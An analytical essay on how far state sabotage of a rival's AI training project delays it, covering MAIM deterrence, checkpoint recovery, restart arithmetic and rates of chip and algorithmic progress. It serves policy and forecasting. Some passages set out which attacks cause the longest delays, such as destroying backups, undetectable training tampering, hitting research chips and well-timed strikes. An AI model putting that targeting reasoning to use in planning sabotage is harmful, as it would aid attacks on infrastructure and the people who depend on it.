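# How much sabotage delays a rival's AI project when chips and algorithms keep improving

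## Why downtime does not measure the delay

Developers produce an advanced AI model in a training run, a computation that occupies thousands of specialized chips for weeks or months. A state that wants to hold back a rival's project could attack the computation, the chips, or the factories that supply the chips. The length of the resulting stoppage is a poor guide to how much later the rival gets the AI system it wanted. It can overstate the delay because chips and training methods keep improving during the stoppage, so a project that restarts late may finish its run faster than it could have before. It can also understate the delay, since a project that has lost much of its computing power may do slower research long after training resumes.

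*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) gave the question practical importance. In it, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and entrepreneur Alexandr Wang argued that states can sabotage a rival's AI project relatively easily, and that no superpower would let a rival turn a lead in AI into lasting dominance. They call the resulting standoff, in which states deter each other from seeking AI dominance by threatening to disable each other's projects, mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM). The threats escalate from spying to identify targets, to covert tampering by insiders or hackers with training data, model weights or chip plants, and, in dire circumstances, to broader hostilities.

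MAIM also recommends that states tell each other which projects would provoke sabotage and how far they would go to stop them, and that they build up inspection and verification. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics, describes the aim as holding off destabilizing work on superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability at nearly all mental tasks) "for some years", until states can move to a more stable and verifiable arrangement. Even if the threats are credible, which is disputed, the plan needs an estimate of how long an attack would delay a project, and in 2025 nobody had a good one. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, lists among its open questions how effective sabotage would be and how long a state would need to build a data center or reach a given level of AI capability.

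### What survives when a run stops

During training, software repeatedly adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that encode what the model has learned, so that the model predicts its training data better. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes the training of six models in unusual detail. The largest has about 375 billion parameters. It learned from 15.1 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) in pre-training, the stage that takes most of the computation, and then from about 1.9 trillion tokens chosen more carefully. Another 13 days of training improved particular skills. Each later stage started from the model that the previous stage produced.

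A checkpoint is a saved copy of a partly trained model from which the run can resume. According to *MoFa* (2025), a paper on predicting the speed of large training runs, the copy must include the parameters, the internal state of the optimizer (the procedure that adjusts them) and the seeds of the random number generators. With all of these saved, a restarted run continues from the last checkpoint.

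Engineers rely on checkpoints because large clusters break down constantly. *From Detection to Recovery* (Lablup, 2026), an operating record of a 504-chip cluster, cites Meta's count of 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training Llama 3 on up to 16,384 chips, or about one every three hours. Lablup's own cluster logged 523 checkpoint events in 55 days, or roughly one every two and a half hours, so a failure at a random moment would destroy little more than an hour of work on average. Median downtime was 1.9 hours when software restarted the job and 3.3 hours when people did.

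Checkpoints are also small enough to copy easily to another city. The finished parameters of the largest K2-Horizon model take up 758 gigabytes, which fits on one ordinary hard drive, and a full checkpoint is several times larger. Destroying a data center therefore does not necessarily erase the training run. To erase it, an attacker must also destroy the backups, or corrupt the model early enough that the backups contain the damage.

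### Compute and effective compute

Compute means computing power, or the number of operations it performs. A run on 10,000 chips that each complete 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second for 100 days uses about 3.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations. Twice as many chips would finish in 50 days if the work divides cleanly among them.

Growth in compute alone can turn a leading training run into a small job for a newer data center. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, estimated that Microsoft's Fairwater Atlanta site could complete 23 runs the size of GPT-4's every month, or about 70 in the 90 to 100 days that GPT-4's training took. The estimate assumes no improvement in training methods.

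But methods also improve. Algorithmic efficiency measures how little compute developers need to reach a fixed level of performance. If a model of a certain quality takes 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations one year and 10<sup>25</sup> the next, algorithmic efficiency has tripled. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks trends in AI, uses this tripling as its central estimate of yearly progress. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency relative to a base year. A project that performs 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations with methods three times as efficient as the base year's has 6 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations of effective compute.

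### From downtime to effective delay

Suppose a project begins a six-month training run on 1 January 2027. On 1 April an attack destroys its data center and every checkpoint. The project finds replacement chips and can start training again on 1 October.

The project's nominal downtime, the time from the sabotage until training can start again, is six months. Its nominal setback is nine months, because it also includes the three months already spent on the lost work. The arrival date is when the project reaches a stated capability level, here that of the model it was training. The effective delay is how much later the project reaches that level because of the sabotage.

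| Case | Training starts or resumes | Arrival date | Effective delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sabotage | 1 January 2027 | 1 July 2027 | none |
| All work lost, nothing improves | 1 October 2027 | 1 April 2028 | 9 months |
| Checkpoint survives, nothing improves | 1 October 2027 | 1 January 2028 | 6 months |
| All work lost, new run three times as fast | 1 October 2027 | 1 December 2027 | 5 months |

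The threefold speed-up is an assumption, but it is close to what Epoch AI's central estimates imply. Those estimates are a threefold yearly gain in algorithms and a 1.35-fold yearly gain in what a dollar of hardware can do. Combined, they give a speed-up of about fourfold a year, or 2.9-fold over the nine months between the two starting dates. To get that speed-up, the project would have to learn of the better methods and spend as much on chips as it did before.

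On those terms the effective delay is shorter than the downtime, because the fresh run takes two months and the interrupted run still had three to go when the attack came. A surviving checkpoint would have helped the project only if the project could also speed up the second half of the old run. Otherwise, destroying the backups, probably the hardest part of the operation, would have gained the attacker nothing.

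Nominal downtime and nominal setback can be measured from calendar dates, but effective delay has to be estimated, because nobody observes when the project would have reached its goal without sabotage. Any estimate depends on a model of how the project would have progressed with and without the sabotage.

### Time, progress, chips and supply

Sabotage can take four different things from a project, and later improvement makes them good to very different degrees.

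An attack that cuts the power but leaves chips and checkpoints unharmed stops the project until the power returns, or until the project can move its work elsewhere, as Wildeford and Delaney argue in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*. The idle weeks are lost, but research done elsewhere in the meantime can shorten the remaining work. This helps only slightly after a brief outage, because even if training gets four times faster each year, it gets only about 5 percent faster in two weeks.

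An attacker who deletes checkpoints or spoils the model destroys progress on the current training run. Better chips and algorithms offset this kind of loss best, because the project can redo the work with less compute than it took the first time. For the same reason, Epoch AI estimates that even without sabotage, training runs should last no more than about nine months, since a developer planning a longer run would do better to start later with better chips and algorithms. Covert tampering can cause a large loss of progress. *Superintelligence Strategy* describes hackers who quietly degrade training so that the finished model performs worse than expected, and compares this to Stuxnet, the malware used against Iran's nuclear enrichment program. If the victim notices only at the end, every checkpoint saved since the tampering is suspect, and the whole run may be lost.

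The loss of installed chips is harder to recover from. Newer chips do more for the same money, and better algorithms reduce the number a given model needs, but the project must first buy the replacements, install them and find power for them. Until then, it loses research as well as the interrupted run, because developers also use their chips to test ideas for later models. Epoch AI therefore counts compute for final training runs separately from compute for research and development as a whole in its breakdown of spending at the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai. A project short of chips may have to choose between finishing its current model and developing methods for the next one.

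Better chips and algorithms do least to make up for the loss of future chip supply. Hendrycks and Khoja consider the supply chains for the best AI hardware so fragile that powerful states could block them for months or years. Better chip designs do not help a project that cannot get the chips. Better algorithms can still get more out of the chips it already has, but researchers can improve algorithms only as fast as those chips allow them to run experiments.

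### Catching up, resuming or slowing down

The restarted run in the timeline concerns one model. A rival state will care at least as much about the models that would have followed it, and how long sabotage delays those depends on what drives progress. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* describes two simplified pictures of that progress. The post is about developers whom a government bars from larger training runs, but the reasoning also applies to sabotage.

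In the catch-up picture, a developer returns to an underlying curve of progress once it can train again. In the resume picture, it continues at its old rate from where it stopped, so it stays behind by the length of the pause. Sabotage adds a third possibility, the slow-down picture, in which lost compute makes the project progress more slowly than before, so it falls further behind over time. A legal pause does not raise this possibility in the same way because it leaves the developer's chips intact.

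The table shows the effective delay for three capability levels after the same outage, from 1 April to 1 October 2027. All cases assume that the checkpoints survive, so they differ only in what happens after the outage. The slow-down column assumes that the project progresses at three-quarters of its former speed after restarting.

| Arrival date without sabotage | Catch-up | Resume | Slow-down |
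|---|---|---|---|
| 1 July 2027 | 3 months | 6 months | 7 months |
| 1 October 2028 | none | 6 months | 12 months |
| 1 October 2029 | none | 6 months | 16 months |

A single six-month outage thus delays the rival by anywhere from zero to 16 months, depending on the picture and the capability level. The catch-up column also understates the delay, because it assumes the project returns to the curve instantly, and training a model takes time even with the best methods.

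AI Impacts expects the outcome to fall somewhere between catching up and resuming, without claiming to know where. One of its thought experiments is to imagine a training run of GPT-4's size in 2018 and consider how much weaker the resulting model would have been. If it would have been much weaker, then methods developed in the intervening years accounted for much of the progress. A developer that sat out those years could still use whatever others had published, but it would lack what it could have learned only from its own large runs.

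The second kind of knowledge probably matters. AI Impacts expects a run of 10<sup>28</sup> operations to go better if the developer did one of 10<sup>27</sup> a year earlier, partly because some algorithmic improvements appear, or start to help, only at large scale. A stoppage also interrupts feedback loops, since working models speed up research, earn revenue, attract investment and keep talented staff from leaving. AI Impacts doubts that staff and money can move easily enough from scaling up to inventing methods for a stalled project to make up the loss that way. These effects make full catch-up less likely, more so for a secretive leader than for a follower that relies on published work.

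The effective delay depends on how long the chip shortage lasts. Suppose the project restarts after a six-month outage, runs at three-quarters speed for one year, and then recovers its former pace. In that year it makes nine months of progress, so it loses three months on top of the outage, and the effective delay stops growing at nine months. If the attacker keeps destroying replacement chips, or the factories cannot deliver them, the delay keeps growing.

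## The arithmetic of restarting a lost run

The share of lost time that a sabotaged project recovers depends on how quickly training speeds up and how long the original run would have taken. Astronomers at the University of Arizona worked out the relation in 1999, half-jokingly, for a researcher choosing between starting a long simulation immediately and waiting to buy a faster computer.

### When waiting beats starting

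Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues (1999), in *The Effects of Moore’s Law and Slacking on Large Computations*, assumed that the computing speed a fixed sum of money can buy doubles every 18 months. A researcher has a job that would take *N* months on a machine bought today. If she waits *s* months, the same money buys a machine 2<sup>s/18</sup> times as fast, and she finishes the job

*s* + *N* × 2<sup>−s/18</sup>

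months from today.

Waiting one month delays the start by a month and cuts the computing time by just under 4 percent. That cut saves less than half a month on a 12-month job, so she should start now, but about a month and a half on a 40-month job, so she should wait. Setting the derivative of the finishing time to zero at *s* = 0 gives the exact break-even length, *N* = 18/ln 2, or about 26 months. Any shorter job finishes earliest if she starts it immediately.

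A job that would take about 41 months if started now finishes soonest if the researcher waits one year. The new machine then needs 26 months, so she finishes 3.25 months earlier than if she had started at once. For any job above the break-even point, the best wait leaves 26 months of computing. If more than that remained, she would finish sooner by waiting a little longer.

The same reasoning works for any steady rate of improvement. Suppose training speed grows at a continuous rate *g*, so that after *t* years it is e<sup>gt</sup> times its starting value. The break-even point, or critical run length, is then 1/*g* years. If speed triples every year, *g* is ln 3, about 1.1, and the critical run length is about 11 months.

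### Epoch AI's limit on training runs

*The longest training run* (Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2022) applied the idea to an AI developer with a fixed budget and a deadline, who must decide when to buy chips and start training. Waiting gets the developer more computing power per dollar but leaves less time to train. The developer gets the most computation by starting 1/*g* years before the deadline, so no run longer than that is worth planning.

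The limit depends on what improves during the wait, and how fast. In 2022 Sevilla and colleagues estimated that computation per dollar grew about 1.32-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency about 1.7-fold, which put the limit at just under 15 months. They took the algorithm figure from research on image recognition, called it the biggest uncertainty in their model, and suspected that it was too low. Luke Emberson and Yafah Edelman updated the calculation for Epoch AI in *Frontier training runs will likely stop getting longer by around 2027* (2025). Epoch's newer rates, 3-fold a year for algorithms and 1.35-fold for chips, cut the limit to 8.6 months, with a confidence interval of 6.1 to 14.2 months. Almost all of the change came from the higher rate for algorithms.

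| What improves while the developer waits | Assumed yearly gain | Critical run length |
|---|---|---|
| Chips (2022 estimate) | 1.32x | 3.6 years |
| Chips and algorithms (2022) | 1.32x and 1.7x | 1.2 years |
| Chips, algorithms and the developer's budget (2022) | 1.32x, 1.7x and 2.8x | 6.5 months |
| The same, with new chips added during the run | 1.32x, 1.7x and 2.8x | 10.2 months |
| Chips and algorithms (2025) | 1.35x and 3x | 8.6 months |

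Growing budgets shorten the limit on useful run length, because a developer that waits also has more money to spend. Nearly half of that effect disappears if the developer can add newly bought chips to a run already under way. Epoch AI considers this feasible with some engineering effort, so its 2025 estimate leaves budgets out.

However, developers do not seem to plan this way. In 2023, students from the Harvard AI Safety Team, mentored by Epoch researchers, tested the model against actual training runs. They merged Epoch's datasets into a list of 746 runs, but only 95 had enough information, mostly because developers seldom publish how long a run took. The longest, from 2019, lasted six months, which ruled out the strictest version of the limit, then 5.4 months, but not the looser ones.

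The evidence gave less support to the reasoning behind the limit. If developers weighed the length of a run against the quality of their chips, they would use recent chips, and longer runs would tend to use older ones. But the average run used a chip design about two and a half years old, which offered roughly half the computation per dollar of the best available chips. Within any one year, longer runs did not use less cost-efficient chips, except in 2016, for which the students had only four runs. The results were similar when they looked only at runs longer than 100 hours, or only at the more compute-intensive ones. People associated with the open-source group EleutherAI told them that researchers generally gave little thought to delaying a run to wait for better chips, partly because chips improve in jumps that are hard to predict.

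The students also found that longer runs got far more computation per dollar, and took this as a sign that developers could have benefited from training for longer. This evidence is weaker than it looks because they charged each run the full purchase price of its chips, so a run twice as long automatically got twice the computation for the same money. Their better objection is that chips still have value after a run ends. A developer that buys chips shortly before its deadline can use them to train its next AI system, so buying late costs less than the model assumes.

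They concluded with more than 95 percent confidence that the model did not describe how developers had chosen the length of their runs, though they still found its upper limits plausible. The arithmetic of restarting after sabotage, however, requires only that better chips and methods are available to the project when it starts again. It does not require developers to plan optimally, because an attack forces the project to wait whether or not it would have chosen to.

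### The restart formula

Suppose a run would take *N* months. After *a* months an attack destroys all the work, and the project can begin training again after a downtime of *D* months. The new run therefore starts *a* + *D* months after the old one did, which is the nominal setback. By then training is e<sup>g(a+D)</sup> times as fast (with *g* now a monthly rate), so the new run takes *N* × e<sup>−g(a+D)</sup> months. Without the attack the project would have finished in month *N*. The difference is the effective delay:

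effective delay = (*a* + *D*) − *N*(1 − e<sup>−g(a+D)</sup>)

The term after the minus sign is the recovery, the time the project wins back because its second run is faster than its first. The expression in brackets is always less than 1, so the recovery is less than *N*, the length of the original run. A project that lost a four-month run will therefore win back less than four months, whether it was down for six months or six years. Once an outage is much longer than the run, each further month adds nearly a full month of delay.

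The critical run length limits how much of a short setback the project can recover. The project recovers at most a fraction *gN* of the nominal setback, where *gN* is the length of the run divided by the critical run length. If the run would have taken four months and the critical run length is just under nine, the project recovers at most 46 percent, so at least 54 percent of any setback becomes effective delay. If a run were longer than the critical run length, a short interruption near its start would bring the arrival date forward, because the project had started too early. None of the 95 runs in the students' data was long enough for that at Epoch's current central estimate.

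### A four-month run

Suppose a four-month training run loses everything after three months and can't restart for another six. Suppose also that algorithms improve threefold a year and chips 1.32-fold, the 2022 estimate, for a combined gain of almost fourfold a year. The nominal setback is nine months, but training becomes 2.8 times as fast in that time. The new run therefore takes 1.4 months and finishes 10.4 months after the original start. The project would have finished in month 4, so the effective delay is about 6.4 months. Better chips and algorithms cut the nominal setback by 2.6 months, but the delay is still slightly longer than the downtime.

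If the latest checkpoint survives, the project has one month of training left. We assume for now that it resumes on new chips but keeps its old methods, because the design of a partly trained model is largely fixed. Nine months of chip improvement shorten the remaining month to about 0.8 months, so the effective delay is about 5.8 months. Destroying the checkpoint as well as the data center therefore adds less than three weeks to the delay.

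The checkpoint matters far more after a short outage than after a long one. If training can restart after two weeks, losing all the work delays the project by about 2.2 months, compared with 0.4 months if the checkpoint survives.

| Downtime | Latest checkpoint | Training left after the restart | Effective delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 months | lost | 2.7 months | 2.2 months |
| 0.5 months | survives | 0.9 months | 0.4 months |
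| 6 months | lost | 1.4 months | 6.4 months |
| 6 months | survives | 0.8 months | 5.8 months |
| 24 months | lost | 0.2 months | 23.2 months |
| 24 months | survives, but a fresh run is quicker | 0.2 months | 23.2 months |

In this example, a surviving checkpoint stops being useful after about 12 months of downtime. After that, the project would finish sooner by starting a new run with current methods than by completing the last quarter of the old one. The checkpoint stops being useful sooner when the run is longer and is interrupted earlier. For an eight-month run interrupted after three months by a six-month outage, the effective delay is about 5.1 months if the project resumes from the checkpoint and 3.9 months if it starts afresh.

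In the six-month case, the effective delay depends only modestly on the assumed rates of improvement. It would be nine months with no improvement and five with infinitely fast improvement. Meta claimed an unusually large gain in April 2026, saying that after rebuilding its pre-training methods over nine months, it could match its previous model, Llama 4 Maverick, with less than a tenth of the compute. The company based this on a trend fitted to small models, and nobody outside it has the data to check the claim. If a sabotaged project made a tenfold gain in its nine months, its new run would take 12 days and the effective delay would be 5.4 months, only one month less than in the table.

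Many runs are shorter than four months, so better chips and algorithms can win back even less time after a restart. According to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), pre-training the AI company Reflection's Beam model took 21.9 days, a second stage took about four days, and reinforcement learning, in which the model practices tasks and learns from its successes, took about four weeks. A project like that could recover at most about eight weeks. The largest runs take longer, and Epoch AI found that training times at the frontier have grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. If that continues, later improvement will offset more of the damage from sabotage.

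### What a surviving checkpoint is worth in practice

An attack that stops the computation but spares the checkpoints resembles the breakdowns engineers handle every day. *FFTrainer* (2025), a paper on faster recovery from failures, gives 30 minutes as the typical interval between checkpoints in large runs, so stopping such a run destroys even less work than the average of about an hour in *From Detection to Recovery*.

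Reflection's pre-training run used 6,144 chips and recovered from 103 interruptions. Training resumed after a median of 9.7 minutes, but the cluster took most of another hour to regain its normal speed, so a typical restart took about an hour in total. The company also had several power failures that disabled its entire fleet. Even so, 77 percent of the run's 21.9 days went to training that counted toward the final model. Cutting the power to a project like this one delays it by the length of the power cut and perhaps a few hours more.

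The project loses much more work if the attacker quietly corrupts the model, as *Superintelligence Strategy* envisages, because engineers must then go back to a checkpoint from before the tampering. Suppose the tampering begins one month into a four-month run and the engineers discover it after month three. They need two weeks to find a clean checkpoint and restart on the same chips. Three months of training remain, so the run finishes after 6.5 months instead of four. The effective delay is 2.5 months, five times the visible downtime. Starting over with better algorithms would save only a few days.

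Restarting from before the tampering works only if old checkpoints still exist. The *K2-Horizon* team saved one every 250 steps in a run of 450,000 training steps and later deleted most of them, but usually kept one from every 5,000 steps. They also copied completed checkpoints to Amazon's cloud storage. Ordinary instabilities in their largest model give some idea of what recovery from tampering might involve. In 40 cases, the engineers went back further than the latest checkpoint. In one of these, the error jumped at nearly the same point in five of the six attempts that got that far, and training passed that point only after the engineers had gone back about 3,500 steps. They could see the trouble in their error measurements, but a careful attacker would try to do damage that does not show up there.

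### Chips, old and new

The formula assumes that the project can buy replacement chips for what it spent on the old ones. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, so an order of a given size would be half as large a share of the market nine months later. But other buyers want those chips too, and a state under export controls may not be able to buy them at any price.

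If the project can replace only part of the computing power it lost, the new run takes proportionately longer. In the six-month case, replacing only half raises the effective delay from 6.4 to almost 8 months, and replacing only a quarter raises it to 10.7. If the project replaces less than about 36 percent, the new run takes longer than the original would have, and the effective delay exceeds the nominal setback. A project that can rent twice as many chips as before halves the length of its new run, but this saves only about three weeks. If it takes those chips from its own research, that research slows down.

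If an attack leaves the chips intact, the project can make up time only through better algorithms, because installed chips do not get faster while they stand idle. Losing the hardware gains makes little difference at the assumed rates. With a lost checkpoint, the effective delay rises from 2.2 to 2.4 months after a two-week outage and from 6.4 to about 6.8 months after a six-month one.

Replacement chips may not be a newer design. Epoch AI studied how long developers keep using a chip design to train the most compute-intensive models. For the five designs since Nvidia's V100 that developers appeared to have stopped using for such models, the median time from the design's release to the last such model trained on it was 3.9 years. A project that restarts after six months might well buy the same design again, perhaps at a lower price. But a project whose destroyed chips were already two or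 three years old would get several years of improvement at once if it could buy the newest ones. Since chips improve much more slowly than algorithms, overestimating or underestimating the improvement in replacement chips matters less than whether the project can get enough of them.

### Moving a half-trained model

A surviving checkpoint helps only if the project can resume training on whatever hardware it finds. A large model is spread over thousands of chips, and its checkpoint normally reflects how the engineers divided it up. *Universal Checkpointing* (2024) describes a common format that lets engineers resume a run with a different number of chips and a different division of the work. A related system in *Diving into 3D Parallelism with Heterogeneous Spot Instance GPUs* (2025) saves a model layer by layer, so that a changed mix of chip types can load it. Engineers therefore have known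 ways to move a run to other hardware, although a model designed for one generation of chips may not run efficiently on the next.

It is less clear whether the model can also benefit from better methods. *K2-Horizon* describes a change to the training data of its largest model almost halfway through the run. The developers kept only the model's parameters, discarded the optimizer's internal state, and raised the learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment, back to its peak over 1,000 steps. The run continued successfully. So a project can resume training without a complete checkpoint, and it can apply some improvements, at least in the choice of data, to a partly trained model.

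Changes to the model's design are harder to apply midway through training. For example, OpenAI's engineers kept altering the system they were training to play the video game Dota 2, then trained a new one from scratch with the final version of everything. The new system needed about 20 percent as much training and won 98 percent of its games against the old one. A project that resumes from a checkpoint probably gets some, but not all, of the benefit of new methods. In the six-month case, this uncertainty changes the estimate by less than a month, because only one month of training was left.

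### Skipping the lost model

The restart formula assumes that the project will retrain the model it lost. But developers train one model after another, and the next one may be due by the time the chips are back. Suppose the project in the six-month case had planned to start a larger run in month 9. It can drop the lost model, start the larger run on schedule, and reach the next capability level nearly on time.

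Repeating the lost run first would give the project the old model in month 10.4, but would occupy its chips for 1.4 months. The larger run would then start late and, if it takes four months, finish about a month behind schedule. If the project skipped the repeat, it would give up a usable older model, but the larger run would produce a more capable one on schedule. A rival state that fears the more capable model would then have gained very little from the attack.

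If the outage ends before the next, larger run is due, the project can skip the lost run and start the larger one on time. If the outage lasts until month 12, the larger run starts three months late, and faster training reduces that to an effective delay of about 1.8 months. Other things being equal, an attack therefore delays the next model more if it comes shortly before that model's run begins than if it comes in the middle of the current run.

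Google's experience in 2026 is a partial parallel, though nobody attacked it and it kept all its chips. Google had promised its flagship model, Gemini 3.5 Pro, for June. 9to5Google reported in *Gemini 3.5 Pro delays due to coding performance* that Google changed the training data late that month, with disappointing results, and inferred that development had partly started over. The trouble did not stop work on Google's smaller models, which it released at a record pace, according to Shao (2026) in *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days*. But the smaller models did not replace the missing flagship, and a project that skips a model has to produce a better one.

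The case for skipping the lost run is weaker if the next run depends on something that only the lost model could have supplied. Developers use finished models to write training data for their successors. About 10 trillion tokens of the pre-training data for *K2-Horizon* were synthetic, meaning generated or rewritten by software. The project also loses the faster research and the lessons about training at scale that the finished model would have brought. Fortune (2026) reported that Meta plans its models as a "scaling ladder", in which each generation tests the approach before the company trains a bigger one. A project that skips a generation misses that test and takes a larger risk with its next run.

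These losses are probably limited, since the project still has its older models and may be able to use other developers' as well. It lacks only the improvement that the newest model would have brought. Suppose the lost model would have been ready in month 4, and that without it the preparations for the next run go 20 percent slower. By month 9, when the next run was due to start, the project has done only four of the five months' worth of work. Finishing the rest delays the run by five weeks.

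Losing the research chips would do much more harm. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that the final runs of released models took about 10 percent of spending on research computing at OpenAI, 12 percent at Z.ai and 23 percent at MiniMax. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data, and models that the companies never released. Much of that work prepares for the next run. If an attack destroys only the chips used for the final run, preparation can continue and the project can skip the lost run. If it also destroys the research chips, preparation largely stops during the outage, and the next run could slip by most of the six months.

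Denain and Wu expected that a developer behind the frontier could learn from the leaders which methods work, do less preparation of its own, and so devote a larger share of its computing to final runs. MiniMax's share fits that expectation but Z.ai's does not, and Denain and Wu considered three companies too few to settle the question. If they are right about followers, sabotage that destroys research chips would delay a leader's next model more than a follower's.

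## How fast chips and algorithms improve

The four-month example assumed that algorithms improve threefold a year and chips 1.32-fold. Researchers broadly agree about chips, but their estimates for algorithms range from almost no improvement to 60-fold a year. Part of that range is statistical uncertainty. The rest comes from researchers measuring different things under the same name. Some of those things would not help a project that has to repeat a lost run.

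### Chips and clusters

Estimates of how much more computation a dollar buys each year have changed little since 2022. Sevilla and colleagues estimated a 1.32-fold gain in 2022, Epoch AI used 1.35-fold in 2025, and *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) cites about 1.3-fold. All three figures seem to come from work by Epoch AI's researchers, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent estimates would be.

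A gain of this size shortens the delay only slightly by itself. In the earlier example, a four-month run loses everything after three months and can't restart for another six. If chips get 1.3 times better each year and algorithms don't improve, the new run takes 3.3 months, and the effective delay is 8.3 months instead of nine.

The largest clusters improve much faster than that. Epoch AI found that the performance of leading AI supercomputers has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2019. OpenAI's GPT-3 took two weeks to train in 2020, and the same run would take under two hours on xAI's Colossus cluster.

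The restart formula should not use 2.5, because that figure includes growth in spending. If a dollar buys 1.35 times as much computation each year, the owners of these clusters must also have spent about 1.85 times as much each year to get 2.5-fold growth. Waiting lets a project buy more computation per dollar but does not give it more money. A project with the extra money could have spent it even if it had not been attacked, probably on a larger model than the one it lost. If it instead uses the money to repeat the lost run faster, it delays the larger model.

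### Measuring progress in algorithms

Researchers estimate algorithmic efficiency indirectly. They compare the performance and training compute of models from different years and credit algorithms with any improvement that the extra compute does not explain. The effects of algorithms and compute are hard to separate because the newest models have usually had both the best methods and the most compute.

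For some time the standard figure for algorithmic progress came from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which covered 231 models from 2012 to 2023. The paper estimated that the compute needed to predict text with a given accuracy halved every 8.4 months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is a 2.7-fold gain in efficiency a year, which people usually round to three, and the interval runs from 1.8-fold to 6.3-fold.

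Predicting text is some distance from the abilities that would worry a rival state. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used scores on benchmarks, the standard tests of skills such as mathematics and programming. The best models soon get nearly everything right on any one benchmark, so the team combined 38 of them, with 179 models, into a single scale of capability. They then assumed that

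capability = *k* × ln(compute) + *b*,

where *k* is how much extra compute helps and *b* is the quality of the methods. To find *k*, they looked at families of Meta's LLaMA models that used the same methods and differed mainly in the amount of compute. The average was 0.168. Among the most capable models of each period, *b* rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a fixed capability therefore fell by a factor of e<sup>0.297/0.168</sup>, or about six, each year.

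The weak point is *k*, which is estimated from three families of four models each. The first two LLaMA families give fivefold and fourfold yearly progress. The third, LLaMA 3.1, gives twentyfold, because compute seems to have helped those models less and the calculation attributes the difference to algorithms. Ho and colleagues doubted the third figure but had no strong reason to exclude it. Including statistical error, their range is 1-fold (no progress) to 50-fold. Their central estimate rose to ninefold when they tracked the models with the best methods at each date instead of the most capable models.

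The highest estimate, a yearly gain of 16-fold to 60-fold, comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by the Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The paper uses models from 2023 to 2025 and includes post-training, the stages that follow pre-training. It fits a line to the models that reached a given capability with the least training compute at each date.

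That method has several weaknesses. Developers of later models are more likely to have tuned them to the benchmarks, and test questions leak into training data over time. Newer models also reason at length before they answer, so some of their compute has moved from training to use. Outsiders have to guess the training compute of many proprietary models. A critic commenting on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* accepted gains of 16-fold to 26-fold in the cost of achieving a benchmark score as reasonable, though "maybe slightly high", but still thought the post overestimated algorithmic progress.

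### Cheaper to run, or cheaper to train

*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) gives an estimate close to the old threefold figure, but it measures the cost of running finished models. It uses prices from April 2024 to November 2025 to calculate the cost of achieving a given score on three benchmarks. For the models that offered the best performance for their price, that cost fell fivefold to tenfold a year.

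Part of that fall came from competition and better chips. To remove the effect of competition, the team looked only at open-weight models. Anyone can download and run these, so sellers can't charge much more than cost. The team then divided the fall in these models' prices by the improvement in chips. On GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, this left a gain of 3.2-fold a year, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 6.8.

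The chip adjustment looks slightly wrong. Gundlach and colleagues assumed that the cost of a fixed amount of computation falls by 30 percent a year, which amounts to dividing by 1.43. The Epoch AI page they cite gives a 30 percent rise in performance per dollar, which would mean dividing by 1.3 and raise the result to 3.5-fold. The choice of models matters far more. Across all open-weight models, not just the best value ones, the adjusted cost of a given GPQA Diamond score did not fall.

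Developers can make a model cheaper to run by training a small model for much longer than usual, so that it performs like a larger one. Tadepalli cites an estimate that cutting running costs tenfold this way takes ten to a hundred times as much training compute. A project trying to finish a training run sooner wants to use less training compute, even if the resulting model costs more to run. Lower running costs would still help it generate training data and do reinforcement learning, since both require running a model many times, but they would not speed up pre-training.

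Tadepalli pooled four estimates and got about 2.5-fold a year, with a range of 1.5 to 7.5. Tadepalli gave half the weight to the price estimate, because the paper is about how much work AI systems can do with a fixed amount of compute, and split the other half equally among the 2024 language estimate, an image recognition estimate of about 2.5-fold, and an estimate of 1.09-fold that leaves out gains that depend on the size of the training run. Only the three training estimates are relevant to a restarted run, and averaging them in the same way gives 1.9-fold.

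### Catching up is easier than leading

MIRI's title refers to catch-up progress, the fall in the compute needed to reach a level of capability that somebody has already reached. Frontier progress is the improvement in the best models that comes from better methods. Ho and colleagues estimated that with compute held fixed, better methods would raise capability by about 0.3 units a year, roughly half as fast as the best models actually improved.

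Catching up can be much faster. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) attributes frontier performance mainly to scale, but reports that models below the frontier came to need far less compute. Among major developers, the compute needed for a modest score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, fell by a factor of 50 over the period studied. With smaller developers included, it fell by a factor of almost 8,000.

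One reason is distillation, in which developers train a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The student needs less training compute partly because someone else has already trained the teacher. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a post revised in February 2026, argues that distillation accounts for most of the threefold yearly gain in *The Price of Progress*. As the largest models improve, the small models distilled from them improve too, and reach performance levels that once required a large model. Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models from their calculation for this reason, which should make their sixfold figure a better guide for a project that has no stronger model to distill from.

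If frontier developers gained 60-fold a year, the critical run length would be only 2.9 months, yet frontier runs have been getting longer. This trend is only weak evidence that the 60-fold rate applies to followers, because developers seldom plan around the critical run length.

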